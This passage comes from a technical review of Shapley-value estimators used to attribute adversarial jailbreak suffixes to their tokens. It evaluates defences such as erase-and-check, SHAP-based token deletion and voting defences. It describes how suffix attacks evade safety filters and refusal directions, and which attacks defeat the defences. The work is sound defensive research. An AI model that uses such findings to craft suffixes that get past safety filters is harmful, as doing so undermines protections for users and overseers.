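KernelSHAP's advantage over permutation sampling also varied considerably between games. In an image game with 14 regions and 1,590 calls, the mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for paired KernelSHAP and 10 × 10⁻⁵ for paired permutation sampling. On crime data with 101 features and 6,188 calls, the errors were close, at 0.57 and 0.64 respectively. Paired KernelSHAP had the lower average error in all 14 games with listed results. Without pairing, it did worse than permutation sampling in four of them.

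### SPEX: searching for a few strong interactions

A fit that lists every group soon becomes impossible for long inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the game as

v(S) = Σ_K F(K) (−1)^{|S ∩ K|}

where K runs over all groups of tokens. The term for K has a plus sign when S contains an even number of its tokens and a minus sign when it contains an odd number. The numbers F(K) are the Fourier coefficients of the game. The method looks for the few that are large:

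1. It scores a structured set of 256 coalitions and computes 256 sums from the scores. Each sum adds up the coefficients of many groups.
2. It repeats this after switching certain tokens between kept and missing in every coalition. The switch reverses the sign of F(K) if K contains an odd number of the switched tokens.
3. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, the pattern of sign changes identifies the tokens in K. An error-correcting code determines which tokens to switch, so one can read the pattern even when noise corrupts part of it.
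4. It removes the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which may reveal more, and continues until it finds nothing new.

With the published settings, the number of calls is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, which is roughly 38,000 for an input of 1,000 tokens and still about 16,600 for an input of 20.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions that require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph (DROP). They used DistilBERT for the reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score words or sentences one at a time. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", such methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX identified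 them as a pair.

This method is poorly suited to large joint groups. A joint pair has four Fourier coefficients of size 1/4, but a joint group of ten has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, so there is no strong one to find. The same is true of a redundant group of ten. The random test masks would not reveal the failure very well, because an attack that needs ten tokens would succeed on only about ten of the 10,000 masks in each test.

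ProxySPEX, a 2025 successor from largely the same researchers, replaces the structured coalitions with a machine-learning model. Thies and colleagues describe it as training decision trees to predict a coalition's score and then extracting Fourier coefficients from the trees. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it does better than KernelSHAP when the budget is below five calls per input (100 calls for twenty tokens) and about equally well with more. Extracting the coefficients can take time that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so ProxySPEX cuts them down, which loses some accuracy. The results are also computed from the trees, so they include any error the trees make.

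### ProxySHAP: fitting trees and correcting the remainder

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, addresses both problems. It also trains decision trees on the scored coalitions, but it computes Shapley values and interaction indices directly from the leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every token in some set R and none in another set L. If the leaf predicts a score of c, and r and l are the sizes of the two sets, the leaf contributes

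c / [r × (number of ways to choose r tokens from r + l)]

to each token in R. It contributes a negative amount to each token in L, with l in place of the first r.

A tree for the running example splits first on whether a is present, then on b, and then, if b is missing, on c. Two of its leaves predict success.

| Leaf | Contribution to a | Contribution to b | Contribution to c |
|---|---|---|---|
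| a and b present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a and c present, b missing | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Three questions are enough to give the exact Shapley values, although the game has three nonzero dividends, including one for all three tokens.

The trees' predictions will usually be somewhat wrong, so ProxySHAP also estimates the Shapley values of the remainder, the difference between the true scores and the predictions. For each token, it multiplies every coalition's remainder by a weight, which is positive if the coalition includes the token and negative otherwise, and averages the results. This estimator uses every score for every token, but its variance depends on the size of the scores. Even if every coalition scores 1, so that every token has a value of 0, the estimates are noisy. Applying the estimator only to the remainder reduces this noise when the trees fit well,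 because the remainder is then small.

The variance bound mentioned earlier applies to this correction and grows with nˢ⁻¹ for groups of s ≥ 2 tokens. For a single token, Thies and colleagues give a bound proportional to log n / m, where m is the number of sampled coalitions. They show that some games reach these bounds, so a better proof could not remove the growth. With twenty tokens, nˢ⁻¹ is 8,000 for groups of four. They recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when m is much larger than nˢ⁻¹. Even in medium-sized games, the correction sometimes made estimates for groups of three or more worse. The bound also assumes that the trees and the correction use separate samples, but ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions for both because this worked better in practice.

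The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, mostly with thirty inputs from each. ProxySHAP estimated interactions with the lowest error at both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. The previous best methods were ProxySPEX when budgets were small and a version of KernelSHAP for interactions when they were large. For many of the table datasets, the explained model consists of decision trees, which favours a method that fits trees, but ProxySHAP also had the lowest error on neural networks. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

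For single tokens, an earlier method (the last row of the language comparison above) that combines trees and correction in the same way had the lowest error in the table when used with pairing.

### What TokenSHAP computes

TokenSHAP is existing software for scoring prompt tokens. For each token, Horovicz and Goldshmidt take the average score of the sampled coalitions that contain it and subtract the average score of those that do not. They call the result a Shapley value, but it estimates the Banzhaf value if every subset is equally likely to be in the sample.

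If an attack needs all ten tokens of a suffix, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512, or about 0.002. TokenSHAP normalises its scores at the end, which could restore the equal shares of 0.1. Normalisation does not help when a suffix contains groups of different sizes. Suppose one token adds 0.5 to the score by itself, and ten others add 0.5 only when all of them are present. Together, the ten tokens get half the credit under the Shapley value, but 2% under the Banzhaf value rescaled to add up to 1.

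TokenSHAP also always includes the n coalitions that leave out a single token, so a small sample does not estimate the Banzhaf value either. With only those coalitions, a in the running example gets 1 and b and c each get −1/2 before normalisation, although neither b nor c ever lowers the score. The published pseudocode caps the sample at these n coalitions, apparently by mistake, as the text and the experiments also include random ones.

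Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that, in their accuracy test, random coalitions clearly improved the estimates only once they covered about 40% of all combinations. For twenty tokens, that would take about 420,000 calls, so the other estimators are a better choice for computing Shapley values for a suffix.

### Choosing an estimator for twenty tokens

None of these benchmarks includes an adversarial suffix. The rankings above may not hold for suffixes, because a sentiment score usually changes gradually as words are removed, while a suffix may stop working abruptly. The table gives approximate standard errors calculated for simple cases, with a suffix of twenty tokens and 2,000 calls. It assumes that the scores of the bare request and the full suffix are already known precisely. The KernelSHAP figures use Mayer and Wüthrich's large-sample variance formula.

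| Estimator | Attack needs all 20 tokens (true value 0.05) | Tokens do nothing, replies random (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired orders, one token at a time | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| Paired KernelSHAP | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Paired KernelSHAP, all coalitions of 1, 2, 18 and 19 tokens scored once | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| Orders with bisection | 0.011 | unreliable |

In the first column, the score is yes-or-no and never varies for a given set of tokens. The figures would be the same if any one of the twenty tokens were enough to make the model comply. In the second column, the model complies half the time whichever tokens are present, and each call returns one reply.

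With a few large groups, sampling orders with bisection seems best if the score is yes-or-no, replies are stable and adding a token never undoes a success. Pairing adds almost nothing in this case. If the score is a precise probability, bisection can't be used, and KernelSHAP with all the smallest and largest coalitions is a reasonable choice.

Trees might also work, but XGBoost, which ProxySHAP uses, by default builds trees at most six questions deep. Their sum cannot contain an interaction among more than six tokens, so an analyst would have to allow deeper trees or rely heavily on the correction. The way coalitions are drawn also matters. A random coalition contains a given group of ten tokens with probability 1/11 if all sizes are equally likely, but only 1/1,024 if all subsets are equally likely, in which case the trees would have almost no successes to learn from.

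**When tokens interact in many small groups**, paired orders are the natural place to start, since a few pairs take few calls and give exact values if tokens interact only in twos. If the pairs give different values, the best next step is probably a PolySHAP fit with groups of up to three, using well over the minimum of 1,350 calls for twenty tokens. SPEX also suits this kind of structure, but it takes far more calls than the PolySHAP fit at that length, so its advantage is on much longer inputs.

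Whether the estimate is exact also depends on the scale of the score. If tokens interact only within ten separate pairs on the log-odds scale, converting the score to a probability or a yes-or-no result produces interactions among many tokens at once.

With noisy scores (second column), KernelSHAP's standard error is less than half that of paired orders, because every reply contributes to all twenty estimates. Paired orders would need about five times as many calls to match it. Pairing doesn't affect the error from noise, since the noise in one reply is independent of the noise in another.

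When replies vary, KernelSHAP gives worse estimates if it scores each of the smallest and largest coalitions only once. These coalitions have the largest weights, so a single unusual reply has a large effect on the estimates. Random sampling draws them repeatedly, which averages out the noise if each draw gets a new reply.

Noise is also a reason to avoid fits with many coefficients. Computing the dividend for a group of ten tokens means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so its noise variance is 1,024 times that of one score. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search for large dividends failed in practice for this reason, and they chose Fourier coefficients because these average the scores instead. A PolySHAP fit with 1,350 coefficients and 2,000 single replies would probably do worse than plain KernelSHAP.

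To check any fitted function, an analyst can score a few hundred held-out coalitions and compare the scores with the function's predictions. All coalition sizes should be equally likely here too, because subsets drawn uniformly at random would almost never contain every token in a large group that acts jointly.

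## What tests on real suffixes have found

*Explain-Delete-Defend* comes closest to testing Shapley values on real suffixes. In it, Djema and colleagues tested their single-step alternative to erase-and-check. Their results are easier to judge if you know what erase-and-check guarantees and how much computation it requires.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced this defence in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. (Their lead author is not the Kumar whose critique of Shapley values came up earlier.) It needs a safety filter, which labels a prompt harmful or safe, and a maximum suffix length d. Against suffixes it works as follows:

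1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Then do the same with the last two tokens deleted, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the bare request. The procedure therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, whatever the suffix contains. For any set of harmful requests, this means that

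share detected with a suffix ≥ share the filter detects without one

So Kumar and colleagues could certify the defence without running any attacks. They only had to measure how well the filter recognises harmful requests without a suffix. The chat model Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A DistilBERT classifier trained for the purpose recognised all of its 120 test requests. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version of the defence passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%.

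Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't depend on how the suffix tokens combine, so the defence handles redundancy well. Deleting a few top-ranked tokens may leave a substitute in place, but erase-and-check checks a version of the prompt without the whole suffix, and so without any of the substitutes. The guarantee rests on that version, so it holds even if deleting some tokens makes the suffix work better. The other versions can only add further rejections.

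The number of deletions the defence has to try depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they could be a block anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try deleting every block of up to d tokens, but if they could be scattered, it has to try every subset.

| Possible position of the attacker's tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| at the end, up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| in one block anywhere, up to 20 tokens | 531 |
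| scattered, up to 6 tokens | about 2.4 million |

Djema and colleagues' objection that one prompt can take hundreds of checks thus applies to blocks in unknown places, not to suffixes. Even for such blocks, the delay can be short. Using DistilBERT on one graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds per safe prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. The average rose to 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens, but they knew of no attack that scatters its tokens.

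The guarantee gives no protection outside these conditions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks such as role-play, where the harmful intent runs through the whole text and there is no suffix to remove. Erasing more tokens did not change the attacks' success rate. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran nine kinds of attack against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time on average with erase-and-check in place.

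In the same tests, the defended model refused 46.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% without the defence. The error rate in the original tests was only 2% or 3%. The gap probably comes partly from the choice of harmless prompts and partly from the filter. The DistilBERT filter was trained on shortened safe prompts, and a filter without that training could make a mistake on any of the many checks it runs on each prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

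### Deleting the top of a ranking

Djema and colleagues tried two ways of replacing erase-and-check's many deletions with one. Method A keeps the DistilBERT filter. It computes each token's contribution to the filter's "safe" score, deletes a fixed share of the prompt starting with the largest contributions, and runs the filter once more. The players are all the tokens in the prompt, including the request's, so this game differs slightly from the suffix game in the earlier sections.

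The researchers appended suffixes of up to 20 tokens to the AdvBench requests and compared two scores, Shapley values estimated with SHAP and leave-one-out effects, which they call feature ablation. When the method deleted a quarter of the prompt or less, it detected fewer than 40% of attacks with suffixes of eight or more tokens. Deleting 55% raised detection to about 75% with SHAP, but leave-one-out never detected much more than 30% of attacks.

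Deleting 55% of the 36-token prompt removes 20 tokens, which is the length of the suffix. The example requests in both papers are single sentences, so this prompt is probably close to typical. If so, Method A works best when it deletes about as many tokens as the attacker added. A perfect ranking would then leave only the request, and each mistake would keep a suffix token and delete a request token. Djema and colleagues report that deleting more tokens makes detection worse, partly because the remaining fragment no longer looks harmful.

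The right share to delete also depends on the filter. In early tests with a different classifier, the method had to delete about ten percentage points more.

Method B uses Vicuna-7B, the chat model that will answer, to score the tokens, and has no filter. It deletes the highest-scoring tokens and lets the model answer what is left. Llama 3.3 judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. With 20-token suffixes, all replies were harmful before any deletion. Deleting 5% of the tokens reduced the share of harmful replies to 20%, and deleting 20% reduced it to about 5%. When between 15% and 45% of the tokens were deleted, the share stayed between 5% and 13%.

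In a 36-token prompt, 5% is two tokens and 20% is eight, rounded up, so deleting two tokens would have stopped four in five attacks. If both tokens came from the suffix, most of these suffixes had very little redundancy.

But the tokens need not have come from the suffix. Deleting the one noun that makes a request dangerous also makes the reply harmless, and the judge is instructed to count nonsensical, generic and empty replies as not harmful. Method B can therefore succeed by damaging either the suffix or the request, whereas Method A has to remove the suffix and leave the request recognisable. The two methods faced such different tasks that comparing them can't support Djema and colleagues' conclusion that where one computes the scores matters more than which scores one uses.

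There is also no comparison with deleting tokens at random, and small changes easily break suffixes. Pratap and colleagues cite published results for SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. Changing 10% of the characters reduced the success rate of suffix attacks to below 1%. The vote accounts for some of that reduction, but random changes might well produce much of the effect attributed to SHAP in Method B.

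The experiments also left out harmless prompts. This matters most for Method B, which has no filter to identify attacks and so would have to delete a fifth of the words in every prompt.

### What the ranking test measured

Before settling on SHAP for Method B, Djema and colleagues tested how well three methods pick out the suffix. They ranked the tokens of 100 attacked prompts by the absolute value of their scores. They then reported the average share of the 20 suffix tokens that appeared in the top 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of the ranking. At 5%, SHAP scored 100% and leave-one-out barely 80%. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered prompts, was slightly behind SHAP. They conclude that SHAP ranks nearly every adversarial token in the top 5%.

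SHAP cannot have ranked all twenty suffix tokens in the top 5%, because that would require a prompt of at least 400 tokens, and these prompts were probably about a tenth of that length. The scores also fall as the cut-off widens, although SHAP's is still above 70% at half the prompt. They therefore cannot be the share of suffix tokens found, which never falls as more of the ranking is included.

Both oddities disappear if the measure is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the suffix, rather than recall. On that reading, the top 5% of the 36-token prompt is two tokens, both from the suffix. The top half is 18 tokens, of which at least 13 are from the suffix, so up to seven of the suffix's twenty tokens are still missing. A random ranking would score 56% at every cut-off, because the suffix makes up 56% of the prompt. SHAP is clearly better than chance, and its first choices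 are very good, but this is a much weaker result than finding the whole suffix.

More importantly, the test only separates suffix tokens from request tokens. A ranking that put the twenty suffix tokens first, in any order, would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether SHAP divides credit correctly within the suffix, and it would not detect if two substitutes had received no credit at all.

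The paper also gives little support for preferring Shapley values to LIME. Its conclusion contrasts the two, although LIME matched SHAP at nearly every cut-off in its results. Leave-one-out did worse, as one would expect if some tokens can replace each other. But Djema and colleagues report that leave-one-out sometimes ranked ordinary words of the request too high, which could explain the gap even if no tokens can replace each other.

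### The missing model calls

The case for Method A is speed. Djema and colleagues say that it needs only "two forward passes", one before the deletion and one after. This leaves out the calls that produce the scores. They estimate Shapley values by sampling orders, and they never say how many samples they used. (They also credit SHAP's success to its being "gradient-aware", although the procedure they describe uses no gradients.)

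Adding the 36 tokens one at a time in a single random order already takes more calls than erase-and-check needs for a suffix. The table below compares the defences that use the DistilBERT filter. Two of them, RandEC and GreedyEC, are shortcuts from Kumar and colleagues. RandEC checks a random 30% of the shortened versions. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's score for "harmful", recomputing all the scores after each deletion.

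| Defence | Filter calls for a 36-token prompt | Detection with suffixes of up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | at most 21 | 100%, guaranteed on the test requests |
| RandEC | at most 7 | over 90% |
| GreedyEC, nine deletions | at most 289 | over 94% |
| Method A with leave-one-out | 38 | about 30% |
| Method A with SHAP, if it uses ten orders | about 350 | about 75% |

Method A is therefore probably slower and less accurate against suffixes than the defence it was meant to speed up. It could save time when the attacker's tokens may be anywhere in the prompt, but Djema and colleagues tested only suffixes and warn that scattered tokens might defeat a single deletion. Method B has the same hidden overhead, and each of its scoring calls runs a model with 7 billion parameters instead of a small classifier.

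GreedyEC uses leave-one-out effects, which did badly in Method A, yet with nine deletions it detects more attacks than Method A does after deleting about twenty tokens by Shapley value. GreedyEC has the advantage of checking the prompt after every deletion, and the two papers may not have used the same suffixes. Still, recomputing a crude score after each deletion seems to help more than computing a better score once, as one would expect if some tokens are redundant.

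### Detecting the pattern instead of the tokens

Earlier work used SHAP scores only to detect attacks. Huber, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted a technique from computer vision to detect attacks that swap words in a text to fool a classifier. They computed SHAP scores for normal and altered texts and trained a second classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart. This detector did better than earlier ones on two benchmarks, needed few training examples, and in some cases worked on a new dataset without retraining.

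This kind of detector works as long as altered texts produce unusual scores, even if those scores are a poor guide to what to delete. It can therefore work even when redundant and joint tokens get equal scores. It is not known whether it would work for suffixes, since swapping a few words in a review is a different attack from adding twenty tokens of gibberish to a request.

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) discuss attacks that change a model's output while keeping the altered words' importance scores low. A defence that deletes the highest-scoring words would then delete the wrong ones.

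Wang and Jia study defences that hide random parts of a prompt many times and take a majority vote. Shapley values are very expensive here. Each coalition needs a full round of voting, and with 1,000 coalitions and 1,000 votes per round, one prompt takes a million calls. Their alternative reuses the votes that the defence has already collected:

score of token i = (1/n) × share of successes among the votes that include i

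This adds only about 0.03 seconds. They prove that it ranks tokens in the same order as the Shapley values of the voting defence, and that when an attacker changes only a few words, some of those words must appear at the top of the ranking.

However, the ranking measures each token's effect on the vote, which can differ from its effect in the suffix. In the running example, a needs b or c. Suppose we add a fourth token that does nothing. If each vote keeps three of the four tokens, every combination that includes a succeeds. Token a scores 1/4 and the other three score 1/6 each, so the useless token ties with b and c. Any three tokens that include a also include b or c, so the votes never test whether a works without them.

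In their tests on jailbreak prompts, the goal was to find the words of the harmful request. Like the ranking test for Method B, these experiments do not show how well a method divides credit among suffix tokens.

### How suffix tokens act inside a model

Studies of model internals give some idea of how the tokens work together. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced a flow of information from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer. It runs through attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppressing this flow reduced the attacks' success rate from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model.

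*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later tokens than other tokens receive. Weakening their influence reduced attack success by up to 84%. According to the paper, the sinks push the model's internal states away from the direction associated with refusal, and this effect accumulates across layers.

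Both interventions treat the suffix's influence as a whole, so they don't measure what each token contributes. This is only a conjecture, but if several tokens push the same internal quantity in the same direction and the model complies once the total is large enough, the tokens might be nearly independent on the log-odds scale. On the yes-or-no scale, they would look like a group in which any q of the k tokens are enough to make the model comply.

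Safety classifiers seem to fail in a related way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* examined four classifiers from the BERT family, which also includes the DistilBERT filter. In these classifiers, the misleading signal forms at the suffix positions in the early layers, then spreads to other positions through attention. An analyst who looked only at the later layers could therefore wrongly attribute the signal to the request's tokens. Scores based on deleting tokens from the input avoid this mistake, because the signal doesn't form without the suffix.

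### How redundant real suffixes are

RandEC's detection rate provides indirect evidence on how redundant suffix tokens are. For a 20-token suffix, RandEC checks six of the twenty shortened prompts, chosen at random. If any one suffix token were enough to hide the request, RandEC would detect the attack only when it checked the prompt with the whole suffix removed, and six random choices would include that prompt 30% of the time. The actual detection rate was above 90%.

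This result gives a rough lower limit on the number of tokens a suffix needs. If any q of the twenty tokens are enough to evade the filter, it detects the request in the q versions that keep fewer than q tokens. Six random choices include at least one of these versions with probability 87% when q is 5 and 92% when q is 6. The suffixes therefore behaved as if they needed at least about six of their tokens. The calculation assumes that all tokens count equally and that every suffix has the same q, neither of which is likely to be exactly true. It also covers only suffixes that evade a filter, and those that work on a chat model may have a different structure.

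For chat models, *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) could prune only a few percent of the tokens in a suffix on average without making the attack less successful. This is evidence against extensive redundancy. If any one token in a twenty-token suffix were enough for the attack, one could prune 95% of the suffix, and if any ten were enough, one could prune half.

The pruning result does not show that nearly every token is necessary. The pruning kept tokens whose removal worsened a graded measure of the attack's strength, but the attack may still succeed without some of them. An average can also hide a few suffixes with a lot of redundancy among many with none. And when pruning does remove a token, it remains unclear whether that token did nothing or other tokens could substitute for it.

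Together, these results make extreme redundancy unlikely in the suffixes researchers have tested, but they don't rule out small groups of substitutes like b and c.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare Shapley values, interaction indices and exact enumeration on real adversarial suffixes. Several similar studies use players other than suffix tokens. Wang and colleagues used the pixels of adversarial images, and *MAStrike* (2026) computes both Shapley values and interaction indices for the agents in a multi-agent system.

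*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) treats whole jailbreak attacks as the players and scores a coalition by how much its attacks help a developer make a model safer. The attacks with the highest individual contributions did not necessarily form the best set. Similarly, the highest-ranked tokens in a suffix may not be the best set to delete.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses the closest method. It divides a language-model agent's instructions into five components and scores all 32 combinations, so it can compute exact Shapley values and interactions. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, and concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable.

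Computing exact Shapley values for a twenty-token suffix is feasible. Kumar and colleagues report that a single check with the DistilBERT filter takes about 0.02 seconds. At that speed, one graphics processor could score every coalition of tokens, about a million in all, in about six hours.
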